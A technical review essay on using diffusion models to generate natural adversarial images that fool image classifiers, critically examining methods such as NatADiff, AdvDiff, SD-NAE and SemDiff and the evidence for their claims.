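For almost any photograph, a tiny change to the pixels is enough to change an ordinary classifier's answer. Adversarial guidance can therefore produce a clean-looking school bus with a faint pixel pattern that makes the classifier predict "snowplow", while the image remains plausible under the diffusion model. This counts as a success, but it is really a constrained attack that took far more computation than usual, and it doesn't show whether snowbanks mislead the classifier.

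Collins and colleagues propose that plain adversarial guidance, the kind AdvDiff uses, usually leaves a hidden perturbation. They generated pairs of pictures, one with guidance and one without, and the two pictures in each pair look almost the same. They also cite two earlier studies of classifier gradients, which found rather different things.

### Short in pixels, long in probability

Such a small change is enough because its effects add up across the image. Near a given image, a classifier's score for a class is roughly a weighted sum of the image's 196,608 numbers. When every number shifts slightly in the direction that raises the score, all the shifts contribute, whereas most of the effects of random shifts of the same size cancel. If the weights are all about the same size, the coordinated shift has about 443 times the effect of a typical random one (the square root of 196,608). A classifier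 can therefore classify images with camera noise correctly and still fail on a pattern that is no stronger.

This does not yet make the hidden pattern the easiest way out for a diffusion model, which responds to probability and not to distance. Take the one-dimensional example again, with true-class images spread normally around 0 and the decision boundary at 2. Add a second number $h$, the strength of a pixel pattern that people can't see, and let the classifier react to it strongly:

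$$p_f(y_a\mid x,h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(x-2)-80h}}$$

An image at $x=0$ can reach the boundary by moving 2 units in $x$, which changes what the picture shows, or 0.1 units in $h$, which makes no visible change. Suppose $h$ varies among real photographs with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Then $h=0.1$ is ten standard deviations out and lowers the log-probability by 50, while $x=2$ lowers it by 2. If the standard deviation were 0.1, $h=0.1$ would lower the log-probability by only 0.5, but the classifier would get about 19% of ordinary true-class photographs wrong, instead of 2.5%.

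So if the classifier is accurate and the diffusion model has learned the distribution of photographs exactly, guidance at the scale that Bayes' rule prescribes should tend to produce visible changes. For the objection to hold, the diffusion model must represent faint patterns poorly, or the guidance must be strong enough to override it, or the guidance must be applied so late that few denoising steps remain to remove the perturbation. All three are plausible in practice, so experiments are needed to settle the question.

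### Gradients computed on noisy images

The first of the two studies, *GradCheck*, is about a different problem. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) made a set of simple pictures, each showing one of four kinds of sports ball on a white background. They trained two classifiers with the same architecture, one on clean pictures only and the other on pictures with diffusion noise. The clean-trained classifier got 99.2% of clean pictures right but only 26.7% of noisy ones, about what guessing would give. The noise-trained classifier got 64.1% of the noisy ones right.

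They then used each classifier to steer a diffusion model toward a chosen ball, 64 pictures at a time, and labelled the results with the same classifier. The noise-trained classifier recognised the chosen ball in 62 of its 64 pictures, compared with 10 of 64 for the clean-trained one. The clean-trained classifier's gradients at successive steps were almost perpendicular to each other, as random directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be.

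In this study, the classifier rejected most of the guided pictures, although Collins and colleagues cite the study for the claim that such guidance yields coherent pictures that the classifier wrongly accepts as the desired class. If the guidance had left hidden perturbations, the classifier would have accepted the pictures. The gradients were close to useless because the classifier had not been trained on noisy images.

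In a follow-up, *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) added noise to photographs of faces in 400 steps. They found that a classifier trained on clean images did no better than guessing even before step 100. At step 100, the picture still has a weight of about 0.88 and the noise about 0.48.

The usual remedy is to give the classifier the clean-image estimate in place of the noisy image. It's an approximation. The correct guidance term uses the classifier's average probability over all the pictures that the noisy image could still become. The remedy uses its probability for the average picture:

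$$\mathbb E\big[p_f(y_a\mid x_0)\mid x_t\big]\quad\text{becomes}\quad p_f\big(y_a\mid \mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]\big)$$

In the one-dimensional example, halfway through the schedule at $x_t=1$, the clean-image estimate is 0.28, and differentiating through it gives a gradient of about 1.1. That is about twice the correct value of 0.5, but much closer than the 3.93 from the noisy image.

On the sports balls, the clean-image estimate raised the number of recognised pictures from 10 to 25 of 64. Vaeth and colleagues then smoothed the gradients over time with Adam, a standard optimisation method that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. With both changes the number rose to 55, while Adam alone left it at 10. On faces, in the 2025 study, the estimate restored most of the lost accuracy but left the gradients less steady than those of a noise-trained classifier. A long running average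 made them as steady for roughly the first half of the noise schedule. But averaging makes successive gradients more alike by construction, and a steady gradient can still point toward a hidden pattern, which should build up if it gets the same small push at every step.

### Confident classifiers and unchanged pictures

The second study that Collins and colleagues cite supports their hypothesis better. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) steered an ImageNet diffusion model toward a species of bird by applying a ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs to the clean-image estimate. In one run, the classifier's loss fell to a low level even though the model failed to produce the bird. This fits the hypothesis, but it is only one example.

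They explain it by smoothness. Training on noisy images amounts to averaging the loss over many noisy copies of a picture. If the picture moves a little, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it and mostly overlaps the old cloud, so the average hardly changes. Shen and colleagues prove that if the loss never exceeds $C$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged loss changes by at most

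$$\frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

per unit of distance. It follows that taking the averaged loss from $C$ to zero requires a move of at least $1.25\,\sigma$. How much protection is that? In a diffusion model $\sigma$ is at most 1, with pixel values usually running from −1 to 1. Changing every number in a 256-pixel-wide picture by the common limit of 8 out of 255 moves the picture by about 28. The theorem therefore leaves plenty of room for hidden perturbations, even against a classifier trained on noise.

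Their simpler experiment is more convincing. They started from random backgrounds and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, without a diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier produced images that resemble the target class, such as a goldfinch, while the ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable.

Research on counterfactual explanations provides further evidence. A visual counterfactual explanation is a small, realistic change to a photograph that changes the classifier's decision, so that people can see what the decision depended on. The changed picture should therefore show the new class, and a hidden perturbation counts as a failure. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) tried to turn a ladybug into a weevil using the gradients of a Swin Transformer classifier that had no adversarial training. The picture hardly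 changed, yet the classifier gave "weevil" a probability of 99%. They were already using the clean-image estimate, so noise alone cannot explain the result. However, their method favours small changes, because it starts from a half-noised photograph and penalises distance from the original.

The outcome can also depend on the direction of the change. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion* (2023) found that, in retinal photographs, a diffusion model guided by an ordinary classifier added barely noticeable diabetic lesions to healthy eyes but removed the lesions from diseased ones. Perhaps weak guidance is enough when the diffusion model would readily produce the result anyway.

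### Cropping, rotating and removing the colour

Hidden perturbations tend to depend on the exact position of each pixel, so cropping or rotating a picture often breaks them. A snowbank is still a snowbank after a small rotation. Collins and colleagues used this as a test. They made cropped, rotated and greyscale versions of each picture, averaged the classifier's probabilities over them, and recomputed the attack success rate. The pictures all came from attacks on ResNet-50, and these are ResNet-50's own errors:

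| Attack | Without transformations | With transformations |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 14.5% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 79.4% |
| Plain guidance, targeted | 99.6% | 35.2% |
| Plain guidance, untargeted | 99.9% | 65.8% |
| NatADiff, targeted | 96.9% | 85.7% |
| NatADiff, untargeted | 99.3% | 96.6% |

Collins and colleagues propose NatADiff, which changes plain guidance in several ways. One change is to add boundary guidance, which steers toward pictures that combine features of both classes.

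The fall from 99.6% to 35.2% is the best evidence for the objection, and it may understate the case. Eight other classifiers, whose gradients were not used, misclassified between 25.8% and 35.0% of the same pictures before any transformation. About a third of the pictures seem to be hard for every classifier, perhaps because Stable Diffusion drew the class oddly. If so, the transformations removed nearly all the errors that ResNet-50's gradient had added. General disruption of the network does not explain the fall, since the other classifiers' error rates hardly changed.

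NatADiff's result is harder to interpret, because surviving the transformations does not prove that a picture contains natural features. AutoAttack, which combines several strong pixel attacks, adds no visible features and still succeeds 79.4% of the time after the transformations. NatADiff also has an advantage in this test, because it averages the classifier's outputs over similar transformations while it generates the picture. This averaging could favour visible features, or hidden patterns that survive transformations. ResNet-50 still misclassified 85.7% of the targeted NatADiff pictures after the transformations, while the other classifiers misclassified only 36.8% to 60.1%. Much of what fools ResNet-50 therefore survives cropping but is specific to ResNet-50.

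The settings differed too. Collins and colleagues applied plain guidance only in the last 200 of 1,000 time steps, when the layout of a picture is mostly settled and guidance can do little except adjust fine detail. NatADiff began guidance at step 700, and between steps 800 and 500 it repeatedly added noise back and denoised again. The late start in the plain-guidance runs also weakens the evidence from the nearly identical pairs, since two pictures that share their first 800 steps are bound to look alike. The results show that plain guidance leaves hidden perturbations as Collins and colleagues ran it, but not that it would if it started earlier.

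### Averaging over transformations

The averaging in NatADiff is a deliberate remedy. At each step, Collins and colleagues apply $n$ differentiable transformations $T_i$ to the clean-image estimate, average the classifier's raw scores $h$, and compute the gradient of the adversarial class's log-probability:

$$g=\nabla_{x_t}\log p_{y_a}\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h\big(T_i(\hat x_0)\big)\right)$$

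Here $p_{y_a}$ turns the averaged scores into a probability. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions raises the score for $y_a$ in one transformed copy but has little effect in the next, so its effect largely averages out. A visible feature raises the score in most copies, so more of its effect remains in the average.

Shen and colleagues used the same idea earlier. Their theorem suggests averaging the gradient over copies of the picture with Gaussian noise added, but pictures have so many dimensions that this would take an impractical number of copies. They instead shifted the copies, changed their size and colour, and blanked out patches. With ten such transformations, the gradients of the ordinary ResNet-50 began to show the colour and shape of the target. They also steered an ImageNet diffusion model by text, using one version of the image-text model CLIP to guide it and a larger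 version to score the results, which reduced the risk of rewarding pictures that merely fool the first version. Their method scored 27.7, and the best of four rival methods scored 25.9. The method also used an adaptive step size, so the improvement cannot be credited to the transformations alone. They concede that only training can remove adversarial gradients completely.

Collins and colleagues ran NatADiff with and without the transformations, attacking ResNet-50 with randomly chosen adversarial classes:

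| | Without transformations | With transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Success on ResNet-50 | 98.7% | 96.9% |
| Average success over nine classifiers | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| FID to ImageNet validation images | 56.7 | 66.5 |
| FID to ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 77.3 |

The average excluding ResNet-50 rises from 42.4% to 51.8%. We would expect better transfer with fewer hidden perturbations, because they tend to work only on the classifier that produced them. The pictures also moved a little closer to ImageNet-A.

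But the pictures made with transformations also moved further from ordinary photographs, and by a larger margin. A distorted picture can fool many classifiers without containing any feature of the adversarial class, so some of the extra transfer may come from the distortion. Collins and colleagues accept that the transformations add a few artefacts but argue that they also add meaningful adversarial features. Their example pictures are consistent with this, but the averages can't separate the two effects. Running the cropping and rotation test on the pictures made without transformations, and asking people what both sets show, would help to separate them.

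Without boundary guidance but with everything else in place, NatADiff's average success was 52.1%, compared with 39.0% for plain guidance and 56.8% for the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came from the other changes, which include the transformations, the earlier start and the repeated denoising. Collins and colleagues nevertheless report that the improved gradient alone did not lead to natural adversarial images. They suggest that averaging removes the nearby hidden perturbations but leaves those further away, so guidance can still make a picture unrealistic.

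### Fixing the length of the push

Collins and colleagues also divide the gradient by its length, $g/\|g\|$, before applying the guidance scale. Augustin and colleagues do the same and then multiply by the length of the diffusion model's predicted mean $\mu_\theta$:

$$\mu_t=\mu_\theta+\Sigma\,\|\mu_\theta\|\,C\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

With $C=0.1$, this let them keep one setting across different pictures and classifiers. An earlier method without it had needed tuning for each picture.

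Normalising the classifier's gradient changes its size but not its direction, so it cannot turn a hidden perturbation into a visible feature. It may even make the problem worse, because a normalised gradient, like PGD's sign steps, discards the original gradient's size and pushes just as hard when the image is already well past the decision boundary. The generated images then no longer follow the density from the derivation.

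### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

The gradients of an adversarially trained, or robust, classifier tend to look like parts of real objects. For an attack on an ordinary classifier, one could take the gradients from a robust one, but then nothing would aim at the target model's own errors. Augustin and colleagues found a compromise. Let $v$ be the target model's gradient, scaled to length 1, and $w$ the robust classifier's. If the angle between them is at most 30°, they use $w$. Otherwise they use the direction

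$$u=\cos(30^\circ)\,v+\sin(30^\circ)\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. This is the direction closest to $w$ that stays within 30° of $v$, so a small step along it still makes the adversarial class more probable to the target model. With this change, the ladybug turned into a realistic weevil. The study of retinal photographs used the same technique for its final model.

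The formula gives the target model's gradient a weight of 0.87 and the robust classifier's contribution only 0.5, yet most of the visible change seems to come from the robust classifier. This is probably because denoising removes much of the faint pattern from the target model's gradient, while the visible features persist and grow. Some of the pattern may well survive, even if the picture shows a realistic weevil.

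The changes to the image do not come from the target model alone. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports angles above 60° for 97.73% of the gradient pairs collected while generating 100 images, so the correction is active nearly all the time. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes an even clearer case, in which the target was a random classifier with meaningless gradients. The method still made meaningful changes to the images, and all of them came from the robust classifier.

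An attacker may not mind where the features come from, as long as the target model makes a mistake. But a counterfactual explanation is supposed to end up showing the new class, which an adversarial image must not do. If a ladybug image is changed until it convincingly shows a weevil, its true label has flipped, so a classifier that labels it a weevil is correct.

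## Steering toward pictures that mix features of two classes

In the ladybug example, the visible features of the weevil came from a second, robust classifier. A diffusion model that accepts text prompts can also supply such features, because it has already learned what most ImageNet classes look like. The boundary guidance in NatADiff, which does not depend on a classifier, steers the picture partly toward the true class and partly toward a prompt that names both classes.

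### Cues of the wrong class in real errors

The idea comes from Collins and colleagues' observation that natural adversarial images often contain features of the adversarial class. They illustrate this with heatmaps of ResNet-50's gradient for the wrong label on three ImageNet-A photographs, one of which is the school bus. Another shows a snail that ResNet-50 labels a cockroach, with the gradient concentrated on the snail and its shadow. The third shows a power switch that it labels a pay phone, with the gradient on the switch. Collins and colleagues suggest that the network associates dark oval shapes with cockroaches and upright boxes with pay phones.

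These cues can come from the surroundings or from the object itself. One could add snow to a picture without changing the bus, whereas the snail itself looks a little like a cockroach. Other errors may come from a missing cue. If a network relies on the ocean to recognise sharks, it may fail on a shark lying on sand, even if nothing in the picture resembles the adversarial class. We shouldn't expect a method that adds features of the adversarial class to reproduce these errors, and three photographs are too few to show how common they are.

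### The boundary guidance formula

At each denoising step, NatADiff asks Stable Diffusion for three noise predictions: one without a prompt, one with the name of the true class $y$, and one with a prompt that names both classes, such as "snowplow and school bus". Subtracting the first prediction from the other two gives two directions:

$$v_y=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t),\qquad v_{\text{both}}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,y_a\text{ and }y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

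The noise prediction that the sampler actually uses is

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y+\mu\,\rho\,v_{\text{both}}-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

$\omega$ and $\rho$ are classifier-free guidance scales, $g$ is the target classifier's gradient averaged over transformed copies of the picture, and $s$ is the scale for that gradient. The mixing weight $\mu$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\mu=0$, the prompt with both names has no effect, which leaves guidance toward the true class plus the classifier's gradient, as in AdvDiff.

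Collins and colleagues set both $\omega$ and $\rho$ to 7.5, and the terms without the classifier then simplify to

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+7.5\,\big[(1-\mu)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)+\mu\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,y_a\text{ and }y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

This is ordinary classifier-free guidance, except that it uses a blend of two predictions instead of one. At $\mu=0.2$, the paper's usual setting, the blend is 80% the "school bus" prediction and 20% the "snowplow and school bus" prediction.

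In the one-dimensional example, true-class images are spread around 0 and the decision boundary is at 2. Suppose that pictures fitting the prompt with both names are spread in the same way around 2. With $\omega=\rho=1$ and no classifier gradient, the finished pictures follow a normal distribution centred on $2\mu$. The share beyond the boundary rises from 2.3% at $\mu=0$ to 5.5% at $\mu=0.2$ and 15.9% at $\mu=0.5$. The pictures shift only in $x$, the visible feature, and not in the hidden pattern $h$, because the two directions contain no information about the target model's weak spots. Other classifiers with a similar boundary in $x$ would make the same errors, so the pictures should transfer.

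Collins and colleagues describe the target as the intersection of the two classes. Taken literally, that intersection is empty, because the oracle gives every image exactly one label. A prompt such as "snowplow and school bus" would normally produce a scene with two vehicles. The hope is that a small weight adds some snow, or something like a plow blade, without the whole snowplow. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Collins and colleagues justify the formula by analogy with classifier-free guidance, which also exaggerates a direction without following an exact distribution.

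### The full algorithm and time-travel sampling

With ResNet-50 as the target, the complete procedure is:

1. Draw the starting noise.
2. At each of 200 DDIM steps, make the three noise predictions and combine them with $\mu=0.2$.
3. From time step 700 onward, also decode the clean-image estimate, compute the normalised gradient of the target model, and subtract it with scale $s=50$.
4. Take the denoising step. Between time steps 800 and 500, add noise again and redo the step, until it has run five times.
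5. Classify the finished picture. If the target model predicts the adversarial class, stop. Otherwise raise $s$ by 15 and start again from the same noise, for at most five attempts.

The algorithm also allows $\mu$ to rise after a failed attempt, but Collins and colleagues kept it fixed in their experiments.

Step 4 is called time-travel sampling. If a denoising step has taken the image from time $t$ to an earlier, cleaner time $t'$, the sampler returns to $t$ by adding fresh noise:

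$$x_t=\sqrt{r}\;x_{t'}+\sqrt{1-r}\;\epsilon,\qquad r=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t'}},\quad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

This restores the noise level but not the old image, because $x_{t'}$ already contains the changes that guidance made. The diffusion model can then adapt the rest of the picture to those changes. For example, if guidance has put a white patch next to the bus, a second pass may turn it into a snowbank. The repeats happen while the picture's layout is still forming.

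Time travel raises the number of denoising steps per attempt from 200 to about 440, and Collins and colleagues report about 103 seconds per picture on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. Their evidence that time travel improves quality comes from earlier studies and one example, in which they add NatADiff's components one at a time to a picture of a tiger, with toilet paper as the adversarial class. Redoing a step also applies the guidance again, so time travel could raise the success rate too, but its separate effect on that rate is unknown.

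### Choosing a similar adversarial class

A tiger has little in common with toilet paper, so a picture that convincingly mixes them is hard to draw. If the attacker doesn't mind which wrong label comes out, it makes sense to choose a class that already resembles the true one. Collins and colleagues call this similarity targeting. They pass every class name through the text encoder $E$ of CLIP, which turns text into a list of numbers, and choose the name whose list points most nearly in the same direction as that of the true class:

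$$y_a=\underset{y'\neq y}{\arg\max}\;\frac{E(y)\cdot E(y')}{\|E(y)\|\,\|E(y')\|}$$

(Their printed algorithm takes the minimum instead, which would select the least similar class. This is probably a slip, since they warn that the method tends to confuse similar breeds of dog.)

With ResNet-50's gradients, switching from random to similar classes raised NatADiff's average success rate over nine classifiers from 56.8% to 68.2%. Plain guidance improved less, from 39.0% to 45.7%. NatADiff's pictures also became more like ordinary photographs, with FID to ImageNet's validation set falling from 66.5 to 51.4, but less like the known natural errors in ImageNet-A, with FID rising from 77.3 to 95.9.

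One reason may be that ImageNet-A leaves out confusions between similar classes, which similarity targeting is meant to find. Confusing two breeds of terrier is also less serious than confusing a bus with a snowplow, and harder for a person to confirm. In addition, CLIP compares the names of classes, and a classifier may not confuse the classes with the most similar names. An attacker who can query the target model could instead use the class that the model ranks second.

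Collins and colleagues also ran the attack on Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog breed photographs, with five generated pictures per breed. Even a random adversarial class in this set is another pet, so the added features have to be small, such as a different coat. With ResNet-50's gradients and random classes, NatADiff's pictures fooled ResNet-152 30.8% of the time, compared with 17.3% for plain guidance. Similarity targeting raised these rates to 37.3% and 19.5%. The method can therefore work without adding a whole foreign object, although these are small samples.

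### What happens as the mixing weight rises

To measure the effect of boundary guidance, Collins and colleagues varied $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5 and kept everything else fixed, including the transformations and time travel. They used random adversarial classes and gradients from ResNet-50. The middle column below excludes ResNet-50, so it measures only transfer.

| $\mu$ | Average success, nine classifiers | Average success without ResNet-50 | FID to validation images | FID to ImageNet-A |
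|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1% | 46.7% | 67.7 | 78.9 |
| 0.1 | 53.4% | 48.2% | 63.6 | 78.1 |
| 0.2 | 56.8% | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| 0.3 | 60.1% | 55.4% | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| 0.4 | 65.1% | 60.9% | 63.4 | 80.2 |
| 0.5 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 61.7 | 80.1 |

Nearly every metric improves as $\mu$ rises, but the largest value is not necessarily the best choice. At high $\mu$, some pictures contain both objects, and others are label flips that show only the adversarial class. The attack success rate still counts these pictures as errors.

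The same problem affects FID, which compares two sets of images without using their labels. A good picture of a snowplow lowers it just as a good picture of a bus would. Drawing one whole object is probably easier for the diffusion model than blending two, so FID could improve because the attack has stopped producing adversarial images. ViT-H, the strongest of the nine classifiers and the hardest to fool by transfer, had the largest increase in error rate, from 32.6% to 53.7%. We would expect this if many of the pictures had changed class, since an accurate classifier would predict the new class and be marked wrong.

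Collins and colleagues chose $\mu=0.2$ because they found no double or replaced objects when they looked through the pictures made at that value, and because it gave the lowest FID to ImageNet-A. The first reason is stronger, because the FID minimum may be chance. Between $\mu=0.1$ and $\mu=0.3$, the FID to ImageNet-A changes by only 0.8, while the FID to validation images varies by about 3 with no clear pattern. The best value also seemed to differ between pairs of classes. If so, a single setting will be too weak for some pairs and too strong for others, and only human labels can show how often it is too strong.

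At $\mu=0.2$ the gain in transfer over $\mu=0$ is a modest 5.1 percentage points.

### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

Collins and colleagues tested prompts that joined the two class names with "and", "next to" or "behind", plus a version of the "and" prompt that began with "A photo of". In ordinary English, "a school bus behind a snowplow" describes two separate vehicles more clearly than "snowplow and school bus" does. They tried each wording with the names in both orders and generated 150 pictures per prompt. Average success ranged from 54.7% for "[true class] next to [adversarial class]" to 62.4% for "A photo of [adversarial class] and [true class]". They chose "[adversarial class] and [true class]", which averaged 59.7%, because the pictures from the most successful prompt did worse on a measure of image quality.

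They conclude that boundary guidance is robust to the prompt's wording, but the test is too small to give much evidence either way. With 150 pictures, each success rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points from sampling alone, so most of the spread could be noise. The chosen prompt scored 56.8% in the main experiment, which used 2,000 pictures. The prompt also has only a fifth of the weight in the blend at $\mu=0.2$, which would hide most differences between wordings even in a larger test.

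### Plots that place the pictures between the classes

Collins and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence that boundary guidance produces pictures that mix features of two classes. For twelve pairs of classes, they passed NatADiff pictures and real photographs of both classes through ResNet-50 and recorded the features in the layer just before its final scores. They then plotted each image as a point on a flat map using UMAP and t-SNE, two standard methods that try to keep images with similar features close together. In the maps, the generated pictures form one or more clusters between the two groups of photographs.

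This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the features come from the network under attack. ResNet-50 computes its scores as weighted sums of these features, so an image's label can change only if the features change in favour of the adversarial class. A hidden perturbation would also cause such a change, so a picture could lie between the two classes on the map and still look like an ordinary school bus.

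The maps also distort distances. t-SNE in particular preserves local neighbourhoods at the expense of the overall arrangement, and the claim that the pictures lie between the two classes depends on that arrangement. A separate cluster might reflect a general difference between generated pictures and photographs. A more informative test would take the features from a classifier that played no part in the attack, measure distances before projecting the features onto a map, and include pictures made at $\mu=0$ and pictures made with no attack. If only the pictures with boundary guidance then moved toward the adversarial class, the maps would support the claim.

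### Changing what the class name means

Boundary guidance changes the prompt by adding a second class name. One can also keep the prompt and change how the diffusion model represents a word in it. *SD-NAE*, from about the same time as AdvDiff, describes a method of this kind. Stable Diffusion first converts each word or part of a word in a prompt into a list of numbers, its token embedding. A text encoder then combines these lists into a text embedding, which conditions every denoising step. SD-NAE keeps the starting noise $z$ fixed and adjusts only the token embedding $e$ of the class name, for example "cat", to minimise

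$$L\big(f(G(z,e)),\,y_a\big)+\lambda\,R(e,e_0)$$

$G$ is the whole generation process, $L$ is the classification loss for the adversarial class, and $R$ penalises distance from the original embedding $e_0$. In practice $\lambda$ can be zero, because the search takes only 20 small steps, which can't move $e$ far.

The test used a ResNet-50 and ten classes with clear meanings, such as broccoli, gorilla and forklift. The researchers chose these by hand from classes where the network correctly labelled at least 90% of generated pictures. For each class, they prepared 20 starting noises that produced correctly labelled pictures when unmodified. SD-NAE succeeded in 43.5% of the 200 runs, compared with 20% for adjusting the text embedding and 10% for adjusting the starting noise. The researchers suggest that the gradient weakens as it passes back through many denoising steps to the starting noise,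 and that changes to the text embedding are partly wasted on words unrelated to the class.

The 43.5% success rate is lower than the rates above 90% for later methods, but the test was stricter. A run counted only if the researchers still saw the true class in the picture, and the classifier had labelled every starting picture correctly. The successful pictures differed from the originals in colour, background, pose or angle of view. One would hope for such changes, since a single token embedding has far less room than the picture itself for a pattern that depends on exact pixels. The test used only one classifier, so it doesn't show whether these errors transfer to others.

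Backpropagating through the entire generation process takes a lot of memory and time. Even with only 20 denoising steps and pictures 128 pixels wide, SD-NAE needed about 22 GB of graphics memory and a minute per picture, and some of the results looked absurd. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) still used it as a baseline, along with AdvDiff, which avoids this backpropagation by changing the image during denoising.

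The poor result for the starting noise is consistent with later work. According to *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), attacks that manipulate a generative model's latent space often fail to preserve the original picture's content, because that space is very sensitive to change.

### Adjusting smiles, jawlines and ears

The network inside a diffusion model shrinks the noisy image to a small grid of features and then expands it again. The features at the narrowest point form a semantic latent space that is convenient for editing. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) lists properties that earlier research found in this space, including linearity and consistency across time steps. Roughly, one direction can stand for "smiling", and moving further along it gives a broader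 smile.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SemDiff*, use these directions for an attack. (This is a different team from the one that developed AdvDiff.) For each attribute they train a small network $F_i$ that outputs a change to the deepest features. Its training loss has one part that uses CLIP to check that the picture changes in the same direction as the text, for instance from "face" to "smiling face". Another part rewards changes that fool the target model $f$. During generation, they add the changes together with weights $w_i$, which they choose at each early step to minimise

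$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\hat x_0),y_a\big)+\lambda_1\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(g(\hat x_0),y\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i|w_i|$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $g$ is a separate classifier, VGG16, that should still predict the true class. The last term keeps the weights small, so that the method combines several slight changes instead of making one large one. Both classifiers receive the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$. When Zeyu Dai and colleagues gave them the noisy image instead, the success rate in a test on faces fell from 100% to 65.7%.

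To make a classifier label a dog as a cat, SemDiff can give the dog cat-like fur, pointed ears and a short snout. Boundary guidance uses the same idea, but in SemDiff a person picks the features in advance. Against ResNet-50, SemDiff succeeded 95.4% of the time with an FID of 26.4, compared with 96.9% and 30.5 for AdvDiff. Across four tasks and two target models, SemDiff had a lower FID than AdvDiff in seven of eight comparisons, with similar success rates. It is less clear whether a picture with a cat's ears, snout and fur still shows a dog. SemDiff relies on VGG16 to keep the picture a dog during the attack, but a GAN search with a similar safeguard produced many label flips.

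The most interesting result comes from faces. The task was to make a ResNet-50 that sorts faces by gender label a woman's face as male, by changing one attribute at a time:

| Attribute | Success, trained on text alone | Success, trained also to fool the target |
|---|---|---|
| Strong jawline | 45.6% | 99.2% |
| Bushy eyebrows | 69.3% | 99.9% |
| Smiling | 90.6% | 100% |

Changing the smile worked better than changing the jawline or the eyebrows, even though smiling does not indicate gender. Zeyu Dai and colleagues suspect that the men in the dataset smile less than the women, and that removing a smile therefore pushes the prediction toward "male". They did not count the smiles, but if they are right, the smile is a shortcut cue like the snow beside the school bus, and changing it involves no feature that people would regard as part of the adversarial class.

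In the right-hand column, where training also rewards fooling the target, even the jawline works almost every time, with less than half the weight. The learned direction may then contain more than a jawline, perhaps a pattern that people don't notice. The left-hand column is therefore better evidence of what the classifier relies on, even though its success rates are lower.

Choosing attributes by hand is practical for faces and dogs but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The team therefore made a version that works on any class, using sun, fog and several kinds of blur as the attributes. This version fooled ResNet-50 98.5% of the time, but its attributes are unrelated to the adversarial class. Blur, for example, can cause errors by hiding the true class without adding a cue for any other.

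## Using saliency maps to keep a reference image's content

An attacker who starts from a reference image of a school bus may want to keep the bus and change the rest of the picture. AdvDiffuser and ScoreAdv both try to do this with a saliency map, which gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1 for how much that area supports the classifier's prediction. During denoising, the attack keeps restoring the reference image where the value is high and lets the steering change the picture freely where it is low.

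### Grad-CAM and Score-CAM

AdvDiffuser computes its saliency map with Grad-CAM, and ScoreAdv uses Score-CAM. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both start from activation maps. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides many small filters over a picture. Each filter produces a coarse grid of numbers, called an activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 activation maps of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a patch 32 pixels wide.

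Grad-CAM works as follows:

1. Run the picture through the network, and record the activation maps $A^k$ and the score $Y^c$ for the class $c$.
2. Compute the gradient of $Y^c$ with respect to every cell, and average it over the $Z$ cells of each map. This gives one weight per map.
3. Add up the maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the picture and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

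In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weight measures local sensitivity, meaning how much the class score would rise if all the values in that activation map rose slightly.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Score-CAM* that this is a poor measure of importance. Suppose either the yellow paint or the row of windows is enough to make the network sure an image shows a school bus. A slight change to one of them then barely affects the network's confidence, so both get weights near zero even though the prediction depends on them. Wang and colleagues also show a picture with three activation maps, where the map with the largest weight covers an animal's head. Showing the network only that area raised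 the class score the least of the three.

Score-CAM therefore replaces the gradient with a direct test. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the picture, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the picture by it, which darkens everything outside the areas where that filter responded. The network then scores the darkened picture:

$$C_k=f^c(X\odot H^k)-f^c(X_b),\qquad \alpha_k^c=\frac{e^{C_k}}{\sum_j e^{C_j}}$$

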